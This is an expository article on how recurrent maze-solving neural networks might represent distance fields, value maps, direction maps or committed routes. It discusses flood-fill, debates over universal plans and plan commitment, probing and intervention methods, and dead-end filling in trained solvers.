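# Distance fields, value maps and committed routes in recurrent navigation networks

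## What a maze solver can store: distance fields, direction maps and routes

A recurrent navigation network is a neural network that solves mazes or similar grid puzzles by repeatedly applying the same computation to its activations, the numbers it carries from one pass to the next. Some of these networks steer an agent and output one move at a time. Others take in a picture of the whole maze and output the finished solution. In both cases, researchers can examine the activations for information about the way to the goal. The activations may encode the distance from every cell to the goal or the one route the agent will take, and either would be enough to reach it.

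An observer who sees only the agent's moves may be unable to tell whether it stores distances or a route, since either can bring it to the goal by a shortest path. Distances imply every shortest route without selecting one, while a stored route leaves out any others that are equally short. Researchers in graph search and robotics worked with both long before anyone looked for them inside neural networks, and most of the definitions below come from that work.

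### A maze as a graph, and one small example

A maze can be represented as a graph whose nodes are the free cells, with an edge between any two cells one step apart. A step goes up, down, left or right and has length one. LaValle (2006), in *Discrete planning*, a chapter of his textbook on robot planning, makes labyrinths this way by shading tiles on a grid. The unshaded tiles are the nodes, and the steps between them are the edges. The solver has the full map. Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, a survey of laboratory devices, contrasts this view from above with that of a robot inside the maze, which has to discover the walls as it goes.

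A ring-shaped maze is enough to raise the problem. The example here is a 5 × 5 grid whose inner 3 × 3 block is wall, which leaves sixteen free cells around the edge. Rows and columns run from 0 to 4, starting at the top left. The start S is cell (0,0) and the goal G is cell (4,4), in (row, column) order.

```
S . . . .
. # # # .
. # # # .
. # # # .
. . . . G
```

The agent has exactly two shortest routes to the goal. The upper route goes right along the top row and then down the right-hand column. The lower route goes down the left-hand column and then right along the bottom row. Each route takes eight steps and has nine cells, counting the start and the goal.

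### Flood-fill and the distance recursion

The usual way to compute distances goes back to an algorithm Lee published in 1961. As Adamatzky describes it, the solver starts at the destination and labels each neighbouring free cell 1. It then labels the unlabelled free neighbours of those cells 2, and continues outward, increasing the label by 1 at each step, until every accessible cell has a label. Wall cells get no label.

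Builders of micromice, small robots that race to the centre of a 16 × 16 maze, call the method flood-fill. The micromouse tutorial *Floodfill* explains the name by comparing the method to pouring water into the goal cell and noting how long it takes to reach each other cell. The program sets the goal's number to 0 and every other cell's to infinity, then puts the goal in a queue. It repeatedly takes the cell at the head of the queue and looks at each neighbour that no wall blocks. If the neighbour's number is larger than the current cell's number plus one, the program lowers it to that sum and puts the neighbour at the back of the queue. When the queue is empty, the numbers are final.

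Together these final numbers make up the distance field: for every free cell s, the number of steps d(s) on a shortest path to the goal. They satisfy a recursion:

d(goal) = 0

d(s) = 1 + min d(n), taken over the free neighbours n of s, for every other cell s from which the agent can reach the goal.

Only the true distances satisfy this definition, even though its second line looks circular because it defines each distance in terms of others. From any cell with a finite value, a path that always steps to the neighbour with the smallest value lowers the value by exactly one each time. After d(s) steps it reaches the goal, the only cell with the value 0. No path can be shorter, because no single step can lower the value by more than one under the recursion.

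The recursion relates each cell only to its neighbours, so it can also be used to repair the field locally. *Quantitative Comparison of Flood Fill and Modified Flood Fill Algorithms* (Law, 2013) follows a micromouse that starts with a field computed for a maze without walls and corrects it as it finds them. In the paper's example, one cell holds a 1, but newly found walls have left it with open neighbours whose smallest number is 2. The rule raises the cell to 3, and its neighbours then need checking. In a sample 16 × 16 maze, the robot crossed 179 cells under either method. Recomputing the whole field at each new cell took 46,080 distance updates before the robot had its best run, while local repair took 793.

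The queue is a convenience for a program that handles one cell at a time. The alternative is to update all cells at once. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "sweep" for a pass that applies an update to each state. Here a sweep is one simultaneous update of every cell from its neighbours' previous values. After k sweeps every cell within k steps of the goal has its right number, and the rest still stand at infinity. On the ring the numbers spread from the goal in both directions, pass the two far corners on the fourth sweep, and meet at the start on the eighth:

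```
after 4 sweeps       after 8 sweeps
∞ ∞ ∞ ∞ 4            8 7 6 5 4
∞ # # # 3            7 # # # 3
∞ # # # 2            6 # # # 2
∞ # # # 1            5 # # # 1
4 3 2 1 0            4 3 2 1 0
```

A recurrent network repeats the same computation, as does the sweep that produces a distance field, so it is natural to expect a distance field inside such a network. Designers have built some networks specifically to compute this kind of map.

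### From distances to values

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, has its own version of the field. Its value function assigns to each state the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The link to distance depends on how the designer hands out the reward. Let the agent receive 1 for being at the goal, at which point the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. Then the best achievable value of a cell is

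V(s) = γ^d(s), and conversely d(s) = log V(s) / log γ.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to turn trained agents' value functions back into step counts. With γ = 0.9, the value in the ring is 1 at the goal, 0.9 in the two cells beside it, 0.656 at the two far corners and 0.430 at the start. Cells closer to the goal have higher values, so an agent makes the same moves by following increasing values as it would by following decreasing distances.

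The formula changes with the reward convention. Many tasks give the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. For these, Opryshko and colleagues derive V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which is about −5.70 at the start of the ring, or −8 without discounting. A third convention gives a reward of 1 on the step that enters the goal. Every other cell then has the value γ^(d−1), but the goal has the value 0 because no reward is left to collect, so the map is lowest where it should be highest. Comparing a network's activations with "the value map" therefore requires fixing the convention first.

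The conversion loses nothing in exact arithmetic, but the value map flattens with distance. The start of the ring and the cells next to it differ by about 0.05, while neighbouring cells a hundred steps from the goal differ by about three millionths, so a small error in a learned value can become a large error in steps. Learned value functions do go wrong over long distances. True distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly. Opryshko and colleagues checked this for the step counts they had recovered. When all three predicted distances were short, the average violation was between 0.002 and 3.1 steps, depending on the learner. Over all triples, it was between 575 and 588 steps. A trained agent may therefore have something close to a distance field around each state but nothing reliable across the whole maze.

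### Why the field contains every shortest path

Suppose cell s is at distance k from the goal and a free neighbour n is at distance k − 1. Stepping from s to n and then following a shortest path from n reaches the goal in k steps, the fewest possible from s. So every move that lowers the distance by one begins a shortest path. Conversely, the first step of any shortest path from s lowers the distance by one. It leaves k − 1 steps to go, so the new cell is at most k − 1 steps from the goal, and if it were any nearer, s would be nearer than k. A path to the goal is therefore shortest exactly when every move on it lowers the distance by one.

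The argument holds only if the agent knows where the walls are as well as the distances. On the ring, a wall fills a whole cell and shows up as a missing label. In a micromouse maze, walls stand between cells, so two adjacent cells can be labelled 5 and 4 with a wall between them. Without a wall map, an agent following the distance field could choose moves it cannot make.

The distance field can also be used to count shortest paths. The goal has a count of 1, and every other cell's count is the sum of the counts of its neighbours that are one step nearer the goal. The start of the ring has a count of 2. If the inner block were open floor, the start's count would be 70, but the distances in the sixteen edge cells would stay the same, because in both mazes the distance is 8 minus the row minus the column. This makes the ring a poor maze for showing that a network has searched, since it could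 get the same distances from the coordinates alone. The distance at the start, 8, is the length of a shortest path, but finding how many such paths there are, or where they go, requires the rest of the field.

A tie is a cell from which two or more moves begin equally short paths. The ring has one, at the start, where (0,1) and (1,0) both have a distance of 7. The distance field doesn't determine which of the two moves the agent takes. In *Navigation functions*, LaValle (2020) separates the numbers from the rule that acts on them, which he calls a local operator. In each state, the rule selects the action that reduces the number most, and he notes that this action need not be unique. He also shows that for the agent to reach the goal, the numbers need only be zero at the goal and infinite where no path exists, and the chosen action must lower them everywhere else. Squaring every distance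 on the ring, for example, wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. Good navigation therefore doesn't prove that an agent's distances are correct, even if the agent does work by descending a field.

### Four kinds of content, and a fifth

On the ring the candidates look like this, for an agent that takes the upper route:

```
distance field     direction map      route set          committed route
8 7 6 5 4          → → → → ↓          x x x x x          x x x x x
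7 # # # 3          ↓ # # # ↓          x # # # x          . # # # x
6 # # # 2          ↓ # # # ↓          x # # # x          . # # # x
5 # # # 1          ↓ # # # ↓          x # # # x          . # # # x
4 3 2 1 0          → → → → G          x x x x x          . . . . x
```

The distance field depends on the walls and the goal but not on the start, so it stays the same wherever the agent stands. A value map under a fixed reward convention has the same property, and the two count as one kind of content here.

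A direction map assigns one move to every free cell, including cells the agent will never visit. Roboticists call this a feedback plan. LaValle (2020), in *8.2.1 Defining a Feedback Plan*, derives it by removing the redundancy in storing a complete sequence of moves for each possible start. After the first move, the agent is in a cell that has its own sequence, so only the first move of each sequence is needed. On the ring, this reduces the number of stored moves from 64 to 15.

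A direction map must give a single move everywhere, so it includes a choice at each tie that the distance field does not. That choice can be arbitrary. In *Solving the Direction Field for Discrete Agent Motion*, Schultz, Kretz and Fricke (2010) computed arrows for simulated pedestrians by flood-fill on a grid that allowed diagonal steps, pointing each cell's arrow to the neighbour from which its number had come. Some regions filled with diagonal arrows when the program went through the neighbours clockwise, and with horizontal and vertical arrows when it went counterclockwise, although the walking distances were equal. On the ring, only the start has a tie, so exactly two direction maps send the agent along shortest paths from everywhere, and they share the other fourteen arrows.

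The route set consists of all cells that lie on at least one shortest path from the current start to the goal. A cell belongs to it if its distance from the start and its distance to the goal add up to the distance between the two, which is 8 here. Every free cell of the ring meets this condition, so the drawing shows only the floor plan. If the start moves to (0,2), the set shrinks to the seven cells from there to the goal through the top right corner, but the distance field does not change. Like the distance field, the route set does not specify which of several equally short routes to take.

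A committed route is a single path from the current start to the goal, even if others are equally good. It includes the decision at the start but gives no action for off-route cells, the free cells that are not on the path the agent takes. The upper route leaves seven such cells. Roboticists would call this an open-loop path. LaValle's *8.1 Motivation* (2020) contrasts it with a plan that still supplies an action if the agent reaches an unexpected state, as the direction map does.

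A route may also record when the agent will reach each cell. Planners need this when obstacles move: LaValle, in *Planning Algorithms*, then pairs each position with a time, because a cell may be free at one moment and blocked at the next. For the upper route, counted from the start, the times are:

```
0 1 2 3 4
. # # # 5
. # # # 6
. # # # 7
. . . . 8
```

On each of these nine cells, the time and the distance to the goal add up to 8. Someone who looked only at cells along the path could therefore mistake a timed route for a distance field, or vice versa. The two differ off the route. They would also differ on the route if times were counted from the present moment, because each time would then fall by one with every step the agent takes, while the distances would stay the same.

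The ring's symmetry makes the differences easy to see. Swapping rows and columns leaves the maze, start, goal, distance field and route set unchanged, but it changes a committed route, turning the upper route into the lower one. The cells (0,2) and (2,0) are mirror images, and for an agent on the upper route they compare as follows.

| Content | At (0,2) | At (2,0) | First move from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
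| Distance field | 6 | 6 | right or down |
| Value map, γ = 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | right or down |
| Direction map | right | down | right |
| Route set | member | member | right or down |
| Committed route | member | not a member | right |
| Timed route | reached at step 2 | no entry | right |

The direction map is hard to classify. It breaks the symmetry only through its arrow at the start; its arrows at (0,2) and (2,0) are mirror images of each other. Following the arrows from the start gives exactly one route, but the map also contains correct moves for the seven cells that this route never touches.

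Some of these contents can be computed from others. The distance field and the walls give the route set once the start is known. With a rule for ties, they also give a direction map, and a direction map with a start gives a committed route. The distances of off-route cells can't be recovered from a route alone without solving the maze again. A system that stores one of these contents has not necessarily computed the others that can be derived from it, as physical maze solvers show. In one device that Adamatzky reviews, the experimenters put a block soaked in acid at the destination of a maze filled with an alkaline solution. After about 40 seconds, once a chemical gradient has formed in the channels, they place a droplet at the source, and it moves to the destination along the steepest gradient. Until the droplet moves, the device contains a field and no route. In another, a slime mould first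 fills every channel with a network of tubes. With food at both ends, the tube on the shortest or nearly shortest path thickens and the side branches collapse, leaving a route without the alternatives.

Software outside the network can also turn a distance field into a route. Opryshko and colleagues read distances out of the value functions of trained agents without changing the agents' weights. They then ran a shortest-path search over states from the training data and stored the resulting list of waypoints for the rest of the episode. In one very large maze, an agent that had never reached the goal on its own reached it in about 81 per cent of attempts with this method. Its value function already contained usable short-range distances, but an explicit search was needed to combine them into a route.

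### Looking inside a recurrent network

Inside a neural network nobody has labelled the numbers. The hidden state is the set of activations that a recurrent network carries from one iteration to the next, and an iteration is one application of the repeated computation. With h for the hidden state, x for the input (here the picture of the maze) and F for the repeated computation,

h(t + 1) = F(h(t), x).

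A looped model is a network that applies the same layers repeatedly to its hidden state, h, before it answers. For the ring, h might contain 32 numbers for each of the 25 grid cells, 800 in all. A network that steers an agent may run one or more iterations before each move.

The output head is the part of the network that turns the hidden state into an answer, such as a move or a drawn path. A tie between routes can be settled either before the output head or in it. For example, network A's hidden state could encode the distance field of the ring, with an output head that picks the neighbour with the lowest distance and chooses right over down when two are equal. Network B's hidden state could encode the upper route, with an output head that reads off the next cell. Both networks would go right from the start and make the same eight moves, but A's hidden state would contain no decision between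 the two routes.

To find out what a hidden state encodes, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations. A probe for distance could be a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at a cell, with weights fitted on many mazes and tested on others. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it.

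An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its hidden state by deliberately changing that state and observing the effect on behaviour. Suppose a researcher overwrites the activations at (0,1) in network A so that they encode a distance of 9 instead of 7, and lets the output head act on the result. The cell (1,0) now has the lowest distance next to the start, and the agent goes down. Without such a change, A and B behave identically on the ring, and so would a network with a suitable output head whose hidden state contained a direction map, a route set or a timed route. Their normal behaviour therefore doesn't show which of these a given network holds.

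## Whether a decoded distance field counts as evidence of a plan

Even if a probe recovers the distance field almost perfectly from a network's hidden state, on mazes outside its training set, whether this shows that the network has a plan depends on the definition of a plan. Planning researchers already disagreed about that definition in the late 1980s. Some counted any rule that gives a good move in every situation, while others reserved the word for a decision the agent has made and will stand by. A distance field with a rule for descending it meets the first definition, but it doesn't meet the second where two routes are equally short, because the distances don't show which one the agent has chosen.

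### A rule for every situation

Classical planning programs took a start state and a goal state and produced a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) specified only a goal condition. Without a start state, the planner cannot commit to one course of events, so it has to prescribe a reaction for each situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and described it as a compact representation of every classical plan. The robot uses whichever part of the plan fits what the environment does at the time.

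In a maze, a direction map is a small universal plan. A distance field comes closer to representing every classical plan, since it retains all the shortest paths. It becomes a plan in Schoppers's sense only when combined with the locations of the walls and a rule for choosing a move. In unpredictable surroundings, such a plan is better than a single stored path, which doesn't specify a move once the agent has left it. The distance field doesn't determine which way the agent should leave the start of the ring, but the two routes are equally long, so the agent can take either without travelling farther.

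Ginsberg asked in his 1989 critique, *Universal Planning*, how large a universal plan would have to be. He defined a universal plan as a function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions, those the agent can execute immediately. Without the restriction to primitive actions, a table could contain the entry "think about your situation and decide", and every conventional planner would have a universal plan.

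Ginsberg's objection to universal plans is a counting argument. A robot with n independent on-off sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. If it has a actuators, each of which may fire or not, there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. A plan can be built as a circuit of g logic gates with two inputs each. Each gate has one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a inputs to gates and actuators comes from one of the g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits of that size. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow on the order of 2ⁿ. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to think between sensing and acting. He objected only to working out a response to every possible contingency in advance, not to preparing for likely ones.

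Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies only to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning vision would be impossible, since computing an arbitrary function of an image takes a circuit exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's hard case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! situations. Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copies a stack of labelled blocks, and showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations. Its central circuit has 152 gates. These don't include the visual system, which keeps a few markers on the relevant blocks and ignores everything else. Chapman admitted that the visual system's internal workings were unrealistic.

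Schoppers accepted that universal plans take up space, but in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) he defended them as stored reactions that save time when the agent has to act. Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, he rejected Ginsberg's estimate because it treats the sensor readings as independent. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but actual universal plans grow only as N³ because their variables can stand for any block.

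Mazes have this sort of structure too. A 5 × 5 grid allows 2²⁵ arrangements of walls, more than 33 million, without counting the choices of start and goal. But the recursion for the distance field is the same in every cell of every maze. A circuit for one sweep needs only one small unit per cell, and a recurrent network can reuse that circuit for every sweep. So Ginsberg's size argument is no reason to doubt that a network could compute a distance field.

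Ginsberg's distinction between looking up an action and thinking still applies. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) describes reactive planning as involving little or no planning ahead, and notes that a universal plan generates no sequence of operators from the current state to the goal. A network that runs sweeps on an unfamiliar maze must compute something before it can move, but the result is a universal plan for that one maze. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separates reactive plans that specify an action in every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. A distance field that a network computes once and then consults at every move fits both descriptions. Decoding the field is evidence that the network has computed something about the whole maze, but not that it has run through any particular sequence of moves.

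### A decision that stays made

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. An agent that reconsidered all its options at every moment would be too slow. Developing an account Bratman published in 1987, they argue that plans help by limiting what the agent still has to think about. Someone who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there, disregards options that would keep her away, and assumes in her other planning that she will attend. According to a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks an adopted plan governs later behaviour and the agent needs a special reason to give it up.

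The architecture that Bratman and colleagues propose has a filter for this purpose. It checks whether a new option is compatible with the agent's existing plans. If so, the agent considers the option. If not, she ignores it unless it triggers an override, a condition set in advance for reconsidering her plans. If the override is too sensitive, she reconsiders at every surprise and her plans no longer save her any reasoning, but if it is not sensitive enough, she misses changes that matter. Even a sensible setting will sometimes leave her with a plan she would have changed if she had reconsidered it.

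A distance field cannot play this role when two moves are tied, because it gives no reason to disregard either one. Bratman and colleagues distinguish plans that an agent has adopted from plans as recipes, which they treat as beliefs about what actions would achieve which effects under what conditions. The distance field looks much more like a set of such beliefs than an adopted plan.

However, an agent without a committed route can still have a plan in their sense. In one of their examples, an agent decides to pick up a book at the bookstore and leaves the choice of route for later. She already has a plan, though an incomplete one. Likewise, a network in a maze with two possible goals might have selected one of them while storing only the distance field to it. When the input specifies a single goal, as in the ring, the main thing left to choose is the route.

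Their theory also gives no general reason to expect a network to settle its route early. Commitment is useful to their agent because reconsidering takes a lot of computation. A network that runs a fixed number of iterations before every move does the same amount of computation whether or not it has already resolved the next tie. However, a network that must output the entire path at once has to settle every tie by the time it produces its output.

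In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) disagreed with both sides about how much plans have to do with action. They argued that a plan resembles instructions in ordinary language, which an agent uses as one resource among others while continually redeciding what to do. They rejected the view that a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple executive carries out. They also held that an agent can act in an organised, goal-directed way without a plan.

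Agre and Chapman's example is Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. When no cube is in line with the bee, the penguin first has to kick a cube against another cube, so that it stops in the right place, and then kick it again from a different side. A conventional planner would construct a four-step plan. According to Agre and Chapman, Pengi follows no plan and chooses each action by reassessing the current situation, which may include ideas about what will happen next. They wanted "planning" to imply at least that a plan is involved, and they called "reactive planning" a contradiction in terms. So for them a series of well-ordered moves is poor evidence of a plan, and finding a stored route wouldn't settle how much that route influences the moves.

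### Following a gradient without a stored route

Neuroscientists have modelled how well an agent can navigate without a route. *Endotaxis* (Zhang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) proposes a circuit that would let an animal track a "virtual odour" to a place it remembers. The circuit has one map cell for each location. When the animal walks from one location to the next, the connection between their map cells grows stronger, until the connections reproduce the graph of the maze. The map cells' activity then peaks at the animal's location and falls off with distance along the paths.

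When the animal finds water, a goal cell stores the current hump in the strengths of its incoming connections. The cell then responds according to how much the present hump overlaps the stored one, so its activity rises as the animal approaches the water. The animal tries the available directions and takes the one that strengthens the signal. Zhang and colleagues calculated this signal for a branching labyrinth whose most distant points are 12 steps apart. The signal fell exponentially with distance over many orders of magnitude, but this relationship broke down if the gain of the map cells exceeded 0.38.

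An animal that worked this way would follow a shortest route one step at a time, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it would need no high-level advance planning. Its neural activity would not contain the distance field to the goal either. The goal cell supplies only one number at a time, for the animal's current location. The map cells encode distances from the animal, and the connections onto the goal cell hold information about distances from everywhere to the water. A trained artificial network, however, normally has the same weights in every maze, so if it has computed distances for a new maze, they must be in its activations.

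Gao (2022), in *A Computational Model of Learning Flexible Navigation in a Maze*, simulated a rat with 2,500 place cells, neurons that each respond to a particular location. While the rat rests, activity drifts along the corridors of the place-cell map. This replay trains the connections from the place cells to cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Afterwards, striatal activity rises as the path to the goal gets shorter, much like a value map. The striatal activity therefore encodes path distance to the goal, whereas the place cells encode locations.

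The simulated rat reached the goal in all 100 test trials. It did so again after Gao closed two passages and later removed three walls, finding the detours and the shortcuts. Before each of these new tests, though, it explored the changed maze for 50 trials and went through another period of replay. It therefore adapted by relearning the maze, and was not tested with a wall that appeared during a run.

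The rat also looks ahead instead of only climbing a gradient. In each three-second cycle, it spends one second on replay, in which activity travels outward from its location along several possible paths. It then picks a direction, favouring paths on which striatal activity reached a high value, and runs for two seconds. Looking ahead helps where the local signal is flat or misleading. The success rate generally fell when Gao lengthened the interval between decisions.

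A researcher who recorded the rat's place cells during that one second of replay could decode a path through the maze that the rat would never take. Such a path is only a candidate. Decoding a route is therefore not enough to show commitment to it, and neither is decoding a distance field.

### What mutual information can separate

One might hope to decide between a field and a route by asking which of them the hidden state carries more information about. The standard measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state h and a route R it is

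I(h; R) = H(R) − H(R | h),

where H(R) is the uncertainty about the route before anyone looks at h and H(R | h) is what remains afterwards. The calculation needs a collection of mazes, because within one maze a deterministic network always takes the same route and there is no uncertainty to reduce.

Let the network see the whole maze x, including the start and the goal, and let it begin from the same hidden state every time. The distance field D is a function of x. So is the route, since the network responds to the same maze in the same way. Anyone who knows x, and has enough computing power, can work out both. If h still contains enough information to reconstruct x, the same is true of h, and therefore

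I(h; D) = H(D) and I(h; R) = H(R).

Both quantities are at their maximum, but the picture of the maze gives the same values before the network computes anything. High values are therefore not evidence that the network has found either the distances or a route.

A distance field determines the route, given the start and a fixed rule for ties, but a route alone leaves the off-route distances unknown. Missing information about the field would therefore be evidence against the network having one. But if the hidden state still contains a copy of the maze, no information about the field is missing, because the field can be computed from the maze, even if the network itself computes only a route.

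Researchers can distinguish an encoded distance field from an encoded picture of the maze by how easily a probe extracts distances from each and how each affects the network's behaviour. Mutual information ignores ease of extraction because it doesn't limit how much computation the decoder can do. A linear probe can read distances from activations that already encode them, but it cannot in general compute them from a picture of the maze.

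If the network instead takes different routes through the same maze on different runs, the distance field does not identify the route, because the field is the same on every run. The open 5 × 5 grid has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners, one for each of the 8!/(4! · 4!) ways to order four steps right and four steps down. If all are equally likely, specifying the agent's path takes log₂ 70 bits, or about 6.1. In the ring it takes one bit. The distance field provides none of this information in either case.

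The maximum is 6.1 bits. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every tie would produce about 5.8 bits, because it would reach an edge early more often than an agent that chose evenly among the 70 paths. It would take the path straight along the top row and then down with probability 1/16, and each of its least likely paths with probability 1/128.

If the output head chooses at random at each move, the hidden state before the first move contains no information about the route beyond what the maze already gives. If the network has already fixed the entire path, that hidden state specifies all of it. Once the agent has moved right, its position alone rules out half of the 70 paths, leaving 35, which take 5.1 bits to tell apart. A researcher therefore has to measure before the first move or subtract the information that the position gives.

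Even 6.1 bits in the hidden state would not establish that it contains a route. If the runs differ because the network starts from random activations, those activations and the maze determine the path before the first iteration, when the network has computed nothing. The state could also contain a distance field and one further number that means "go right when tied" or "go down when tied". On the ring, this number would identify the route completely, even though the state stores no path. In the open grid, it could produce only two of the 70 paths.

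### A working criterion and its critics

These considerations suggest three conditions for saying that a hidden state contains a commitment to a route:

1. The state selects among ties. Of two or more equally short continuations, it singles out the one that the agent will take.
2. The selection stays the same when irrelevant things change, for example when someone puts a wall on the route that the agent was not going to use.
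3. The selection controls later moves. If a researcher changes it, without altering the maze or moving the agent, the agent goes the other way.

A distance field fails the first condition, however accurate it is and however much the network relies on it. Network A from the previous section also fails it, because its output head breaks the tie. The paths that Gao's rat replays fail the third condition, because most of them lead to no movement. A direction map can satisfy all three conditions through its arrows at the ties, and so can the distance field with the extra number for breaking ties. The criterion therefore distinguishes a state in which the choice is already settled from one in which it is still open. Distinguishing a stored route from a direction map requires a separate test, such as moving the agent to an off-route cell.

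Schoppers would presumably object to the first condition, because he designed universal plans to avoid choosing a single route. A network can fail the condition and still have the right move for every cell in the maze, which a network with only one route does not. His objection is sound if "plan" is meant in his sense, but the criterion only tests whether the network has committed to one route.

On Bratman and colleagues' account, the criterion is too strict, since a plan to reach the goal may leave the route open. Its second condition is also too weak, because keeping a decision is easy when nothing relevant has changed. The commitment they describe is evident when a somewhat better option appears and the agent does not stop to consider it. To test for this in a maze, one could open a wall partway through a run so that a new route saves two steps. An agent that recomputes everything at each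 move would take the new route, while a committed agent might not. This is a problematic requirement, however, because training for shortest paths penalises any network that ignores shortcuts. A network might therefore abandon its route at once and still have been following it until then.

Agre and Chapman would question the third condition, which assumes that a plan determines what the agent does. If a plan is one of several resources the agent uses, changing it may redirect the agent only some of the time. One can allow for this by measuring how often the moves follow the altered selection, without requiring that they always do.

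Agre and Chapman's work on Pengi raises a harder problem, because the surroundings can make an agent look more committed than it is. Once an agent on the ring has stepped right from the start, the upper route is the only shortest one left. It will follow that route for the remaining seven moves even if it stores only distances and works out each move from scratch. It could change course without lengthening its path only if the maze had further ties between shortest routes along the way.

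## Choosing mazes in which a field and a route predict different things

Further ties along the way exist only in mazes with loops, and researchers have trained many recurrent solvers on mazes without loops. A maze without loops is a tree, in which exactly one path joins any two cells unless the agent doubles back. The route set then contains only that path, which is also the committed route. A researcher can still check whether the hidden state encodes distances for off-route cells, but no probe or intervention can reveal a choice between routes, because there is only one route.

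Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, introduced 180,000 mazes of this kind, in three sizes from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 pixels. Their generator starts with a grid of cells walled off from one another. It moves at random to a neighbouring cell it has not visited, removes the wall between the two, and backs up whenever it runs out of unvisited neighbours. Each removed wall connects one new cell to those already visited, so no loop can form. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the solution. A network's answer counts as correct only if every pixel matches, which is fair because each maze has only one solution.

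### A solver that needs neither distances nor a choice

In a tree, a network can find the path by elimination. A dead end is a free cell with walls on three of its four sides. Unless it is the start or the goal, it can't be on the path, so the solver fills it in as if it were wall. This may turn the next cell into a dead end, which the solver fills in the following round. When no dead ends remain, only the path is left. In the drawing on the right, the numbers give the round in which each cell disappears, and x marks the cells that stay:

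```
maze             dead-end filling
S . . # .        S x x # 1
# # . # .        # # x # 2
. . . . .        3 4 x x x
. # # # .        2 # # # x
. # . . G        1 # 1 2 G
```

These numbers are not distances to the goal, since cells (4,0) and (4,2) both disappear in round 1 even though one is eight steps from the goal and the other is two. The method also does not choose a direction at a junction. It treats the start and the goal alike, so swapping them would change nothing.

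At least one trained network appears to work this way. In February 2023, a researcher trained a recurrent convolutional network, which updates every part of an image from its surroundings using the same weights, on 9 × 9 mazes, then ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. Negative values, meaning "not on the path", spread inward from the dead ends, and positive values spread from the start and the goal. At each junction, the network seemed to wait until all but one of the branches had been filled. This interpretation is based only on pictures from a single maze, which show the network's output, not its hidden state.

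Dead-end filling also occurs outside convolutional networks. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026), a learned energy function guides a search that starts with every open cell switched on and turns off one dead-end cell per move. The mazes in that paper are also trees.

Mazes with loops would reveal dead-end filling. The ring from the first section has no dead ends, so the method leaves all sixteen cells wherever the start is. Those cells match the route set when the start is in the corner, but include nine extra cells when the start is at (0,2).

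### How maze solvers fare when the mazes have loops

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tests two existing solvers on mazes that differ from the training set in more than size. DT-Net, by Bansal and colleagues, is a recurrent network of the same design as the one in the 2023 experiment. PI-Net, by Anil and colleagues, is an implicit network, which computes its answer from a fixed point, a hidden state that another iteration would not change. Both were trained on loop-free 9 × 9 mazes in which the start was always a dead end. An answer counted as correct if it was a shortest valid path.

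With 3,000 iterations and only maze size varied, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, while PI-Net began to fail on mazes larger than 59 × 59. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. With 100 mazes per size, the standard error on 0.72 is about 4.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain DT-Net's drop. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so DT-Net doesn't implement it exactly.

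To add loops, Knutson and colleagues took a tree and opened each remaining wall with a probability p, which they call percolation. Accuracy fell quickly as p rose above zero, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations made no difference. When DT-Net was wrong, it left the loops in its output, as dead-end filling does. Over 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, its output exactly matched that of dead-end filling, including the mistakes, 98.8 per cent of the time. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net emulates the algorithm, at least when the start is a dead end. PI-Net's output often looked similar but lacked some stretches of path, so its agreement with dead-end filling was low.

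The choice of maze matters for anyone who decodes a path from such a network. On trees, DT-Net's late activations would probably contain only the agent's route, as if the network had committed to it. On a maze with a loop, the same network keeps both ways round, because it eliminates only the places that cannot be on the path, which is enough to leave a single route on a tree.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 during training sharply improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Even at p = 0.01, about 15 per cent of the training mazes have at least one loop. A 9 × 9 picture contains 5 × 5 cells, with the openings between them drawn as extra pixels. The cells form 40 neighbouring pairs, of which a tree connects 24, and each of the other 16 walls opens with probability 0.01.

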